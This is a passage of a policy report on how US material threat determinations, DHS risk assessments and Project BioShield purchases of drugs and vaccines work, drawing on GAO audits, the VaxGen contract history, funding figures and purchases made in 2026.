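DHS cited a simpler, parallel analysis as evidence that the results were sound, noting that it had confirmed 75% to 80% of the agent priorities. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it shows less if both analyses drew on the same beliefs about terrorists. A buyer would also want to know which agents' priorities the simpler analysis did not confirm.

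The committee had the stronger argument about purchases, because a buyer needs to know how attackers might respond to a new drug. But DHS was right to doubt a model in which terrorists always find the most damaging attack, and neither side had a tested way to predict what terrorists would do.

### Later methods

When the final report came out in September 2008, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future assessments. It had already made some changes for the 2008 assessment, including a new way of calculating relative risk. A committee member had helped develop the method, but its results were still shares without units. DHS also planned to work on models of terrorists' decisions in fiscal year 2009.

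By 2010 DHS had come close to the committee's position in its lexicon. In the entry on probabilistic risk assessment, the general method it had used in 2006, DHS warned that when people choose whether to cause an event, its probability may depend on its consequences. The assessments are classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far DHS applied this idea in them. In 2011 GAO still described a method that began with judgments about what an adversary was likely to do.

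By April 2016, DHS had identified 102 of its programs that could affect the national risk of CBRN terrorism and was in the early stages of estimating how much risk each could remove if fully carried out. Such estimates are closer to what a buyer needs than a ranking of agents, because they concern the effect of spending money.

### What the assessments cost and who used them

GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments. These almost certainly include material threat assessments, since DHS had issued only seven terrorism risk assessments by mid-2011. Each assessment cost very roughly $3 million on average, which is small compared with the cost of developing a new drug.

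Their use was less impressive. GAO examined all 12 of the relevant interagency response plans that DHS had developed:

- The assessments directly informed two plans, because the planners considered them more accurate than DHS's earlier assumptions.
- For seven plans, officials said that the assessments had provided background information, but they could not document it.
- Officials did not use the assessments for the other three plans, and for two of those they told GAO that they had not known the assessments existed.

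GAO also looked at seven DHS capabilities for detecting or responding to an attack. The assessments directly informed only one, BioWatch, a program that tests the air for biological agents. DHS had used them to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk. Officials said the assessments had partly informed five others, but GAO could verify this for only two. DHS did not need them for the seventh.

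Some of this may reflect poor record-keeping, since GAO found that the plans were generally consistent with the assessments. GAO recommended written procedures on when and how officials should use the assessments, and DHS agreed. In April 2016 DHS told GAO that it had put the work on hold indefinitely, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

These findings show that a department can have an estimate of likelihood that does not reach the people who need it. They concern planning and equipment at DHS, and do not show how HHS used the assessments when it bought medicines.

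### Whether to leave probability out

Congress did not require a probability for a material threat determination, and there is a good argument for that choice. There have been too few biological attacks to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophic one from past frequency, as forecasters do for hurricanes. *Federal Efforts to Address the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Gottron and Shea, 2010), a study for Congress, adds that the standard techniques are harder to apply when adversaries adapt.

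Experts have also disagreed widely. Gottron and Shea cite a commission that Congress set up, which concluded in December 2008 that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted urgently. But a group of scientists who studied biological and chemical weapons said the threat of bioterrorism was exaggerated. The commission's forecast is hard to judge even in hindsight. Someone mailed ricin to President Obama in April 2013, but few people would call that mass destruction.

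Timing is another reason to leave probability out of a threat finding. A terrorist group can form, change its aims or collapse well before a new drug is ready, so a Secretary who had to wait for intelligence that an attack was likely might act too late.

The best reply is that a rough estimate can still be useful. Analysts can give a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly they believe, given the evidence, that something will happen. Suppose an attack with Agent A was really one-fifth as likely as they estimated, and an attack with Agent B was five times as likely. An attack with Agent A would still be four times as likely as one with Agent B. Estimates too crude to predict an attack may therefore be good enough to set priorities.

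Leaving probability out also creates a practical problem, because buyers have to judge it anyway. Suppose HHS can afford a drug against only one of the two agents, and the drugs cost the same and work equally well. If officials choose the drug for Agent B to save as many lives as possible, they are acting as though an attack with B is at least as likely. Unless they write that guess down, nobody can compare it with the intelligence or correct it later. The guess may come from a recent headline, a company's lobbying or a disease's frightening reputation. Gottron and Shea similarly warn that investing without a proper assessment can leave some risks uncovered and lead the government to spend too much on smaller ones.

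Defenders of the current law can reply that the determination only makes an agent eligible, and that officials can then use the terrorism risk assessments to set priorities. Likelihood is also only one consideration. HHS might sensibly buy a drug for Agent B first if a cheap and effective one already exists and nothing promising exists for Agent A. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on buyers using the estimates, and GAO's findings about DHS's own planners give reason to doubt that they will.

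On balance, it makes sense to keep the probability of attack out of the determination and to require a rough written estimate of it before a large purchase. Officials could then compare that estimate with the break-even probability, the likelihood of attack at which the purchase would just be worth its cost. The estimate would not have to be public.

The form of the estimate would matter because intelligence agencies often describe likelihood in broad categories such as "remote", "unlikely" and "even chance". Yearly likelihoods of 1 in 50 for Agent A and 1 in 5,000 for Agent B would probably both count as remote, which would hide the hundredfold difference between them. Over ten years, which is closer to the time needed to develop a drug, the chance of at least one attack would be about 18% for Agent A and 0.2% for Agent B.

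## How the assessments behind a determination are made

The material threat assessments behind DHS's determinations estimate how many people a serious attack with one agent, or one class of agents, would expose. No such attack has happened with most agents, so analysts base the estimate on intelligence, laboratory results, computer models and expert opinion.

### Choosing the agent

DHS begins with the agents that rank highest in its terrorism risk assessments, according to PHEMCE. Those rankings take likelihood into account, so an agent that terrorists seem unlikely to use may never get a material threat assessment.

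DHS cannot have followed this order at first, because it issued its first biological ranking in 2006, two years after the anthrax determination. HHS can also ask for an assessment, as it did for smallpox in 2010.

The rankings can also be out of date. DHS planned a new biological ranking for 2014, but GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) reports that the next full version after 2010 did not come out until May 2017. DHS managers had sensibly told their staff to address outside criticism of the method first.

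### Drawing the scenario

DHS then asks intelligence officials to describe a plausible attack with many casualties. Analysts consider whether a group could acquire the agent, make enough of it and spread it effectively. They also make assumptions about the amount released and the weather.

The choice of scenario probably affects the result more than any later calculation. Even with the same agent, an attack on a whole district could expose a hundred times as many people as an attack on one building. In its June 2011 letter to GAO, DHS called the scenarios "consensus scenarios", although HHS had complained of being left out of the key decisions.

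A severe scenario suits a buyer who wants enough medicine for a bad case. It works less well for comparing agents, because specialists on one agent may imagine a worse attack than specialists on another. The first agent would then look more dangerous even if the two were equally dangerous.

### Estimating the dose and deciding

Modelers next estimate how the agent would spread, how quickly it would weaken, and how much of it people in its path would take in. They report how many people would receive each of several dose levels, which is much more useful than a single total because a person who takes in a trace may stay well while someone closer to the release dies.

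Other departments may comment on the draft, and the Secretary of Homeland Security then decides whether the threat is sufficient to affect national security. The assessment estimates how many people would be exposed, but not how many would die. By law, HHS assesses the health consequences of an agent after the Secretary has found it to be a material threat. The Secretary could therefore make a determination with a careful estimate of exposures but only a rough idea of deaths.

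In practice the gap is probably smaller. The Secretary must consult HHS, and the terrorism risk assessments include estimates of deaths. HHS also doesn't always wait for a determination. By June 2011 it had modeled attacks with several chemicals that were not on the Secretary's list.

### Intelligence about intent

Intelligence officers look for evidence that a group or government wants a weapon, such as public statements, intercepted messages, purchases and reports from informants. Statements alone are weak evidence. For example, GAO noted in 2017 that the Islamic State had advocated using biological weapons, but a group can call for such attacks without doing anything to prepare for them.

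Secret programs are harder to judge. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. American intelligence had suspected the real cause of the outbreak, but Western governments did not understand how large the program was until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

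Intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in 2002, when they told American leaders that Iraq had biological weapons. Inspectors found none after the invasion. A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that nobody is working on a weapon, and a confident report can be wrong.

### Evidence of capability

The Soviet program proved that a large state could turn several diseases into weapons. It is much weaker evidence that terrorists could do the same, because they do not have thousands of scientists or a network of protected laboratories.

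The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a better comparison. It had money and trained scientists, and it clearly wanted to kill many people. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack with botulinum toxin and anthrax, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

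An analyst can reasonably conclude from Aum's biological failures that intent and money are not enough, but cannot derive a probability from them. Some people find it reassuring that a rich and determined group could not do what many had assumed was easy. However, the Japanese police did not recognize the biological attacks when they happened, so a more competent group might have had the same freedom to work. Aum's failures are also a poor guide to what a group with better scientists or newer technology could do.

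Aum's record also makes the absence of any chemical agent from the 2011 list more surprising, since sarin was the weapon that worked.

### Laboratory results

DHS runs its own biological laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its scientists study how long an agent survives outside the body, how well it overcomes the body's defenses (its virulence) and whether existing medicines work against it.

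These experiments can correct important mistakes. Analysts had often relied on data from substitute or unrelated organisms because there was little research on the agents themselves. Officials told GAO in 2017 that research at the center since the 2010 risk assessment had changed 62 data points for eight biological agents. DHS may have used the older figures in its determinations for some of those agents. The changes did not necessarily undermine any determination, but they are a good reason to repeat assessments periodically.

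DHS used the 2010 assessment to identify 22 priority gaps in its knowledge and expected filling them to take six to ten years. The center's budget for this research was only about $8 million in the 2016 plan year. DHS also checks that each year's research plan complies with the biological weapons treaty, and this review has delayed or changed some projects. The review is necessary because research on how a weapon might behave can look much like work on a weapon, but the review also encourages scientists to ask narrower questions.

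Scientists cannot deliberately infect people with a deadly agent, so they have to estimate the human dose from animal studies and from rare accidents or outbreaks. Even a perfect experiment cannot show whether a terrorist group could obtain or use an agent, because it shows only how the agent behaves when experts handle it.

### Models and expert opinion

Computer models combine these results to estimate what would happen in a city. They also help identify which assumptions matter. If doubling the assumed survival time of an agent hardly changes the number of people exposed, DHS can spend its research money elsewhere.

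A model's results are hard to check because nobody can release a dangerous agent over a city to test them. Researchers can test parts of a model with harmless particles, but those do not reproduce everything about a living organism.

DHS turns to expert opinion where there is no data, especially on what terrorists would choose to do. For the 2017 biological risk assessment, it surveyed 15 specialists, mainly experts on terrorism, including members of the intelligence agencies. Officials at the Fort Detrick center wanted more people to take part, but participation was voluntary. DHS recorded whether each answer came from official reporting or the specialist's own opinion, so that readers could tell them apart.

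That assessment included more than 600,000 attack scenarios with predicted effects, and a computer calculated the consequences of each one 10,000 times. Repeating the calculations shows how much the results vary when the inputs vary within the ranges analysts chose, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief that most of the 15 specialists share. The number of calculations may make the results look more certain than they are.

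The 2017 version included models of how terrorists choose among attacks, which the National Research Council had called for in 2008. DHS told GAO that it had acted on 12 of the council's 13 recommendations, but GAO did not independently check whether the changes were adequate.

### From exposed people to treatments

DHS gives its exposure estimates to HHS, which calculates how many people would fall ill, need hospital care or die. HHS had issued 19 modeling reports by June 2011. Twelve were on biological agents (including four on anthrax), five were on chemicals, and two were on radiological and nuclear devices.

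The numbers in the following example are invented. An attack exposes 100,000 people to a bacterium that does not spread from person to person.

| Dose | People exposed | Share who fall ill if untreated | People who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70,000 | 5% | 3,500 |
| Medium | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| High | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 20,500 |

Most of the people are in the low-dose group, where human data is usually poorest. A modest error in estimating the effect of a small dose can therefore increase the expected number of patients by about half. If 20% of this group would fall ill instead of 5%, the total rises from 20,500 to 31,000.

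HHS then has to estimate two quantities of medicine, the first of which is for prevention. People who have inhaled a dangerous dose may feel well for days, and doctors cannot quickly identify them. Officials might therefore offer a preventive drug to everyone who was in the area, perhaps 500,000 people, even if the attack exposed only a fifth of them.

The other quantity is for treating people who fall ill anyway. Suppose 20,500 people would fall ill without a preventive drug, 80% of them take it in time, and it works for 90% of those who do. The drug prevents 14,760 illnesses, and the other 5,740 people need treatment. If distribution is slower and only half take the drug in time, 11,275 people need treatment, almost twice as many for the same agent and attack.

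Some of HHS's models account for differences in age, sex, weight and lung function. Some compare possible responses, including how quickly officials detect an attack and hand out medicine. For a contagious disease such as smallpox, HHS also has to estimate how many other people the first patients would infect.

In its 2011 comments, HHS emphasized that the modeling reports were not its final product. Working groups use them to write requirements, first for the scenario as a whole and then for particular products.

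### The 2011 audit and what the departments fixed

Any mistake in the DHS scenario carries through to HHS's estimate of how much medicine it needs. If DHS had estimated three times too many people exposed at every dose level in the example, HHS would have planned for about three times too many patients.

HHS therefore had a strong reason to want a say in the assumptions. But GAO found in 2011 that DHS had consulted HHS unevenly and had no written procedures for its assessments. HHS officials told the auditors that early and consistent involvement affected how useful an assessment was to them. DHS had sometimes skipped workshops with other departments to save money on travel. That seems unwise, since the assessments could influence very large purchases.

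DHS officials said that cooperation depended on personal relationships, which can work well until the people involved leave. HHS did not have written procedures for its own modeling reports either, explaining that its methods were still improving and that each agent causes harm differently. GAO responded persuasively that HHS could write down who should comment on a report, and when, without committing to a fixed scientific method.

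The departments later settled the main dispute. A senior DHS official signed a joint plan on October 10, 2012, and the head of ASPR signed it on November 15. The plan set out each department's role in conducting material threat assessments and issuing determinations. GAO reported that BARDA and the DHS division responsible for the assessments also agreed in May 2013 to work together on modeling the response to an attack. GAO eventually closed all three of its recommendations as implemented.

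In one recommendation, GAO had asked HHS to write procedures for its own modeling reports. HHS cited the 2012 plan for the DHS assessments as evidence that it had done so, and GAO somewhat generously accepted this. In its 2017 report, GAO described the assessments as a collaboration between the two departments, but it did not test whether officials were following the plan or whether the estimates had become more accurate.

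In 2017, GAO found that no federal process compared all the main biological dangers, including terrorism, weapons made by states and natural outbreaks. The biological risk assessment covered only attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, so a process that begins with its ranking can easily miss a danger from another source.

Officials have since planned more regular reviews. ASPR's *2024 Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Strategy and Implementation Plan* calls for a yearly risk analysis and for a review of the scenarios and models behind a quarter of the threats each year. At that rate, officials would reconsider each threat about every four years.

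ASPR's plan says that the government should add determinations as new threats emerge and rescind them if threats wane. This suggests that officials think a Secretary can withdraw a determination. However, PHEMCE can only make recommendations to other departments, so the Homeland Security Secretary would still make the decision. ASPR does not name any determination that a Secretary has rescinded.

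### Which office does the work in 2026

In October 2017, the Chemical and Biological Defense Division of DHS's Science and Technology Directorate, the department's research branch, led this work.

In a reorganization two months later, DHS created a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which Congress established in law in December 2018. Currie (2021), in *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, told a House subcommittee that the office had absorbed the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and most of the Office of Health Affairs. It also became the Secretary's adviser on medical and health security. This made it an obvious candidate to take over the threat assessments, or at least to influence them.

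The Science and Technology Directorate remained a separate part of DHS, and its leaders were still planning work on biological threats in September 2026. It is therefore the most likely author of the assessments in 2026, but public evidence does not confirm this.

### Whether AI is part of the assessments

FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), a report on a public discussion with three of the directorate's leaders, describes AI as one of the technologies changing the threats. Biosurveillance, which DHS uses to detect biological, chemical and agricultural threats, had become one of the directorate's three main priorities.

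Most of the specific AI projects in the FedScoop article are for defense. In May 2026 DHS asked companies how AI could improve biosurveillance, and in September it opened a prize competition for AI methods of identifying biological threats. The article does not mention material threat assessments. These projects do not show that DHS has changed its attack scenarios to account for AI, though it may have done so in classified work.

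AI would probably matter most in the judgment about capability. If an AI system could help a group solve problems that would otherwise require an expert, analysts might consider a wider range of attackers plausible. The system would not by itself change how a known agent spreads in the air or how many people a given dose makes ill, so DHS could keep much of its exposure model and reconsider who could carry out the attack.

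Evidence for such a change would be hard to get. Analysts can test an AI system's answers to scientific questions, but Aum's failures suggest that lack of knowledge was only one of the cult's difficulties. Analysts would also need to know whether the system could help people do practical work that they could not do without it.

### Secret evidence and outside checks

Critics can fairly object that the public has to take these findings on trust, because independent scientists cannot check the scenario, the dose estimates or the quality of the intelligence. Officials could exaggerate a threat to protect a program, or repeat an old mistake for years, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

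DHS has also been publishing less about threats in general. It last published its annual Homeland Threat Assessment in 2024, according to Newswav's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office*. The annual assessment is separate from the classified studies of individual agents, but without new editions, outsiders have less to compare those studies with.

The government has a strong argument for keeping detailed scenarios secret. Publishing one could show an attacker which methods DHS considers most damaging and which defenses are weakest, which might increase the danger the study is meant to reduce. ASPR similarly publishes its strategy and budget forecasts but withholds its annual review of the stockpile because the quantities are sensitive.

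Some independent checks are possible despite the secrecy. GAO's auditors obtained and reviewed the DHS assessments for their 2011 report. In October 2011, GAO issued a separate classified report on how DHS used its assessments, and three months later it published a version with the sensitive parts removed. The National Research Council's review of the 2006 biological assessment is stronger evidence that outsiders can help, because it found mathematical mistakes in the classified study.

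GAO's two audits examined how departments worked together and whether officials used the results, but not whether the exposure estimates were correct. The council reviewed a terrorism risk assessment, which is a different kind of study from a material threat assessment. A regular review of the material threat assessments by independent scientists with security clearances would answer much of the objection without publishing the scenarios.

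DHS could also publish the date of each assessment, the date of its last review, the departments that took part and a general statement of confidence. This information would be of little use to an attacker, but it would let Congress and the public see whether a current determination depends on an estimate from 2006.

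## How a determination leads to buying drugs and vaccines

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that an agent is a material threat, HHS makes most of the remaining decisions. The section of Title 42 of the U.S. Code that contains the threat test also sets out the steps between the determination and a purchase with money from the special reserve fund.

### The steps to a purchase

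| Step | Who decides | What can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Judge what exposure would do to public health, and whether the country needs a countermeasure | HHS | HHS sees no need for one |
| Check which countermeasures exist and whether they are suitable | HHS, after consulting DHS | Existing products are good enough |
| Call on companies to develop a missing product (optional) | The President, on a joint proposal from both Secretaries | Nothing, since HHS can buy without a call |
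| Select a product for the stockpile | HHS, after consulting DHS | No product is good enough or close enough to approval |
| Commit money from the fund and notify Congress | HHS | The fund has too little money |
| Agree on a contract | BARDA | The two sides cannot agree on terms |

If the two Secretaries want a call for development, they should tell the President roughly how many doses the government would buy, how safe and effective the product must be, and what each dose might cost. Companies would then know what the government wants before they spend much of their own money. In the call, the government promises to buy the first product that meets the conditions, as long as Congress has provided the money.

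HHS has more freedom now than it had in 2004. At first the President had to approve every purchase, on a joint recommendation from the Secretaries of HHS and DHS. President Bush delegated that approval to the director of the White House budget office, and Congress abolished the requirement in December 2016. HHS must still consult DHS when it selects a product, and it must tell four congressional committees about each decision to use the fund. It must also tell them which competing suppliers it rejected, if any, and why.

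When HHS selects a product, it must consider how much of it the stockpile needs, whether companies could make and deliver that amount within ten years, and whether the product lacks a significant commercial market. The last is only a factor to weigh, so HHS can buy a product that hospitals also buy, as it did in 2026.

### Which products qualify

A security countermeasure can be a drug, a device or a biological product such as a vaccine. HHS must normally find that the product is both a priority and necessary against an agent covered by a determination. The FDA must also have approved the product, or HHS must have enough data to conclude reasonably that it will qualify for approval within ten years. Alternatively, a product qualifies if the FDA has authorized it for emergency use.

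Critics of the rule allowing the government to buy unapproved products pointed out that most drugs that enter the approval process fail, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2011. The government could therefore end up stockpiling medicines that never win approval. The risk is real, but requiring approval first would have excluded almost everything the program was meant to create.

The definition also covers products that treat harm caused by another countermeasure. The smallpox vaccine that the government bought after 2001 can cause serious complications, especially in people who are pregnant or have eczema or a weakened immune system. HHS could use the fund to buy a treatment for those complications, even though the treatment would do nothing against smallpox itself.

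The law lets HHS buy a second product for the same purpose if it is safer, works better or otherwise improves preparedness. By 2007 the stockpile held enough of that smallpox vaccine for 300 million people, but HHS decided that people at high risk of complications needed a safer one. In June 2007 it agreed to pay Bavarian Nordic, a Danish company, $500 million for 20 million doses, enough for 10 million people.

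### What the government guarantees

Under the original terms, HHS promised to buy a set quantity of a product at a fixed price, and the company received most or all of the money on delivery. If the product failed, HHS could cancel the contract and pay nothing. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2007 that the promise to buy reduced a company's market risk, the chance of finishing a product that nobody buys. It did not reduce the development risk, the chance that the product fails during testing.

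This protected taxpayers but suited few companies. Large drug makers could afford the development costs but had more profitable projects to work on, while small companies that wanted the contract might lack the money to reach the first delivery.

Congress has since made the terms more generous to companies. A first contract can run for up to ten years if the work is difficult enough, and HHS can renew it for up to five years at a time. HHS can make a company the federal government's only supplier for a set period, or pay it to keep spare factory capacity ready. In return, the company must normally seek FDA approval on an agreed timetable.

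### An invented $400 million contract

Suppose HHS orders 20 million doses of a new vaccine at $20 each, for a total of $400 million.

| Payment before delivery | Legal limit | Amount | If the vaccine later fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 10% of the contract | $40 million | The company must repay it |
| Each milestone | 5% of the contract | $20 million | The company keeps it |
| All milestones together | 50% of the contract | $200 million | The company keeps it |

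A milestone might be the end of a successful clinical trial or the first full-size batch from a new factory. HHS can pay the advance only if it decides the project needs the money to succeed.

If the company takes the full advance, reaches four milestones and then fails, it keeps $80 million in milestone payments and owes the government the $40 million advance. HHS then loses $80 million, or as much as $120 million if the company cannot repay the advance. A small company that has spent the money on a now-useless factory may be unable to repay it. Under the 2004 terms, which had no separate milestone payments, HHS could have lost at most the $40 million advance.

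The statute is not entirely clear on whether the advance counts toward the 50% cap. Read most naturally, it caps only the milestone payments, so the company could receive $240 million before delivering anything. The Congressional Research Service described the limit as half of the total award, which would be $200 million.

HHS can also pay less for a product that the FDA has not yet approved. In this example, it might pay $15 for each dose on delivery and another $5 if the FDA approves the vaccine before the contract ends. The company would earn $300 million for delivering the vaccine and another $100 million for getting it approved. The second payment gives the company more reason to finish expensive tests once its doses are in the stockpile.

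### The VaxGen anthrax vaccine

HHS awarded its first BioShield contract in November 2004 to VaxGen, a small California biotechnology company. The $877.5 million contract was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. HHS planned to give each person three doses, so the order would have protected 25 million people.

There was a good case for a new anthrax vaccine. The existing one dated from 1970, and its approved schedule required six doses over 18 months. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, judged it safe and effective enough to use but "far from optimal". VaxGen's vaccine was based on a single anthrax protein made by genetic engineering.

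The timetable was much harder to justify. Deliveries were due to begin by the end of 2006 and finish a year later, although VaxGen still had to complete clinical testing. The law then allowed HHS to order a product up to eight years before delivery, but HHS gave VaxGen about three years for the whole order.

Technical problems repeatedly delayed the work. The vaccine was not stable enough in storage, so the FDA put a planned trial on hold in November 2006. VaxGen then missed the deadline for starting the trial, and HHS cancelled the contract in December.

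Critics said HHS should never have chosen VaxGen, a company with weak finances and a record of failed products. HHS replied that VaxGen had won an open competition after a thorough review, and that delays are normal in drug development. VaxGen reportedly blamed the government for changing its requirements.

GAO reviewed the failure in October 2007 and faulted both HHS and VaxGen. HHS had awarded the contract when the vaccine was at a very early stage and still had important manufacturing problems. VaxGen had accepted a schedule that it lacked the expertise and money to meet. The FDA's requirements for using such a vaccine in an emergency were also unclear at the start, so VaxGen's complaint was partly justified.

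The basic mistake was to order 75 million doses before anyone knew whether VaxGen could make the vaccine reliably. The payment terms probably made matters worse, because a company with little cash had to pay for its own delays, but more money would not necessarily have produced a stable vaccine.

The cancellation made the full $877.5 million available again, so the main loss was about two years of work. HHS had meanwhile bought 10 million doses of the older vaccine from the company now called Emergent BioSolutions. They cost about $24 each, twice VaxGen's price, although Emergent had no development risk. Critics objected to the price, and Emergent answered that it had the only licensed vaccine and was meeting an urgent need. The collapse of the VaxGen contract gave some support to that answer, because VaxGen never delivered its cheaper vaccine.

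### What Congress changed

President Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act on December 19, 2006, the same week HHS cancelled the VaxGen contract. Congress had been working on the bill well before then, so the cancellation did not prompt the bill.

The Act allowed the new BARDA to pay for late-stage development before a product was ready for a BioShield contract, and it introduced the milestone payments. With these powers, HHS could have paid VaxGen to solve the stability problem before deciding whether to order 75 million doses.

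The change was smaller in practice at first, because HHS gave BARDA's duties to the office that had been managing BioShield and planned to rename that office. In 2013 Congress allowed BioShield contracts to cover advanced research. BARDA now had an incentive to buy products it had already invested in. In 2019 Congress required HHS to give every product the same consideration for the stockpile, whether or not BARDA had funded it.

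The other early contracts did much better than VaxGen's. By June 2007, HHS had ordered nine products, counting the two radiation drugs in the last row separately.

| Product | Threat | Doses ordered | Contract value | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaxGen vaccine | Anthrax | 75 million | $877.5 million | Never |
| Older vaccine | Anthrax | 10 million | $242.7 million | Before purchase |
| ABthrax, an antibody drug | Anthrax | 20,000 | $165.2 million | 2012 |
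| Anthrax immune globulin | Anthrax | 10,000 | $143.8 million | 2015 |
| Safer smallpox vaccine | Smallpox | 20 million | $500.0 million | 2019 |
| Botulinum antitoxin | Botulinum toxin | 200,000 | $362.6 million | 2013 |
| Liquid potassium iodide | Radiation | 4.8 million | $17.5 million | Before purchase |
| Ca-DTPA and Zn-DTPA | Radiation | 475,000 | $21.9 million | Before purchase |

Four of the five unfinished products won approval, which is a good record for drug development, but it took a long time. The FDA approved the safer smallpox vaccine 12 years after HHS ordered it, though HHS could stockpile doses before then.

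The quickest purchases were of medicines that needed no further development. All the contracts completed by June 2007 were of this kind, and HHS had awarded each without open competition. The Congressional Research Service questioned why HHS had used BioShield for these purchases instead of the normal process for stocking existing medicines. The question was fair, because Congress had designed BioShield to create new medicines.

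### The money

Congress provided $5.593 billion for the ten fiscal years from 2004 to 2013. It released the money in stages, with up to $890 million available in the first year and up to a total of $3.418 billion through 2008. This stopped HHS from spending the whole sum on the first products available.

The BioShield Act limited the fund to purchases. Before the Act took effect, HHS had spent $50 million from the fund on botulinum antitoxin, partly to process horse blood and set up farms for the horses that supply it. HHS could not get the antitoxin without the horses, but it probably could not have paid for this work from the fund after July 2004.

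By March 2011, Congress had removed $1.176 billion, about a fifth of the original sum:

- $710 million went to BARDA to develop countermeasures.
- $304 million went to basic research on biodefense and new infectious diseases.
- $137 million went to pandemic influenza.
- Congress cancelled the remaining $25 million.

HHS had committed about $2 billion to purchases by then. Moving money to BARDA probably helped more companies than it hurt, because the VaxGen case suggested that products were failing during development. Still, a company could reasonably complain that Congress was weakening its own guarantee.

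Congress appropriated the first ten years' money in advance. Later funding has been less certain because Congress authorized it without appropriating it in advance, and an authorization only permits Congress to provide money later. Congress authorized $2.8 billion for fiscal years 2014 to 2018 and $7.1 billion for 2019 to 2028. HHS may use up to half of the $7.1 billion for BARDA's development work.

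Annual appropriations rose from about $255 million for fiscal 2014 to about $825 million for fiscal 2024, which is more than the $710 million a year that the current authorization would average. But a company that begins a long project must now trust Congress to keep approving the money each year.

ASPR (2026) estimated that preparing for all of the government's priority threats would cost $66.9 billion over five years, which is $33.5 billion more than the government would have if funding stayed at its fiscal 2026 level. Those figures cover research, development and stockpiling by several agencies, so the shortfall is not BioShield's alone. The estimate also comes from the agencies that would receive the extra money. Even so, officials cannot afford a countermeasure for every threat on their list.

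### Determinations that led to no purchase

After the first four determinations, DHS issued no more until September 2006, when it issued nine. It had used its first ranking of biological risks to help decide which agents to include. HHS expected no further determinations unless technology advanced or its understanding of the threats changed.

By March 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, HHS had used the BioShield guarantee to buy products against anthrax, botulism, radiation and smallpox, the first four threats to receive determinations. It had made no BioShield purchases against plague, tularemia, glanders, melioidosis, typhus, Ebola, Marburg or Junin, more than four years after their determinations.

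A determination need not lead to a purchase. The standard treatment for typhus, for example, is doxycycline, a cheap antibiotic that many companies make and that officials already planned to use against anthrax. HHS could agree that typhus was a material threat and still see no reason to pay for a new drug. Ebola had no approved vaccine or treatment in 2011, so the obstacle there was more likely the lack of a product close enough to approval.

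HHS also failed to buy some things it wanted. Radiation had a determination, HHS had decided that it needed a treatment for acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a large dose of radiation, and the fund had money. HHS asked companies for proposals but ended the competition in March 2007 without a contract, apparently because none of the proposals met its minimum requirements.

### How PHEMCE sets priorities

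A determination does not rank an agent against the others on the Secretary's list. PHEMCE, which HHS set up in July 2006 and Congress wrote into law in 2019, is mainly responsible for that ranking.

According to ASPR, DHS works with the intelligence agencies on deliberate attacks, while specialists in human, animal and environmental health consider where a new disease might emerge naturally. PHEMCE combines their advice with estimates of whether each threat could cause a public health emergency, and gives priority to the threats it thinks pose the greatest risk to national security. PHEMCE therefore considers natural disease more directly than DHS does in its attack scenarios.

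PHEMCE then decides what kind of product to support. A drug that works against several threats may be better value than one designed for a single agent, especially if nobody knows which agent will appear. But a broad-spectrum drug may work less well than a specialized one, and antibiotics don't work against a poison such as botulinum toxin. PHEMCE tries to balance the two kinds and publishes its plans in a strategy and a multiyear budget, partly so that companies can see what the government may want later.

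HHS must also review the stockpile every year. For each new purchase or replacement, it has to identify the threat, consider whether the same money could do more good elsewhere, and plan how state and local officials would distribute the product. The review matters because medicines expire, and a vaccine that looked affordable as a single purchase can take up much of the budget if HHS has to replace it every few years.

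State officials have had little say in these choices. Andy Pickett, who directs emergency preparedness at Pennsylvania's health department, complained that PHEMCE gives no voice or vote to the people who use its products (Murphy, 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*). This is a serious weakness because a drug that suits a federal planner may need refrigeration or several injections, which would make it very hard for a county health department to hand out in two days.

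### Purchases in 2026

On August 28, 2026, the Japanese drug maker Shionogi announced that Project BioShield had ordered $36.9 million worth of cefiderocol, an antibiotic for infections that resist many other drugs. It was the first order under an April contract worth up to $482 million, according to *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

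Unlike the products Congress had in mind in 2004, cefiderocol already had FDA approval for certain urinary infections and pneumonias, and hospitals already use it. The contract also pays for studies of whether the drug works against plague and melioidosis. Both diseases have had determinations since 2006, and HHS was still looking for better treatments 20 years later.

CIDRAP adds that the contract includes plans for an American factory and for testing the drug in children with pneumonia, both of which would be useful even without a plague attack. The first order was less than 8% of the contract's maximum, and BARDA can decline the later options, so the total may end up well below that maximum.

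Anthrax also remained a priority. On September 1, Emergent BioSolutions (2026) announced that BARDA would pay about $24 million for more Cyfendus, the company's newer anthrax vaccine. The company did not mention Project BioShield, and BARDA has other funding, so the money may not have come from the special reserve fund.

Cyfendus does much of what HHS had wanted from VaxGen. It is the older vaccine with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and it requires two doses. The FDA approved it in July 2023, almost 19 years after HHS signed the VaxGen contract, for use with antibiotics in people already exposed to anthrax. The evidence that it works after exposure comes entirely from animals.

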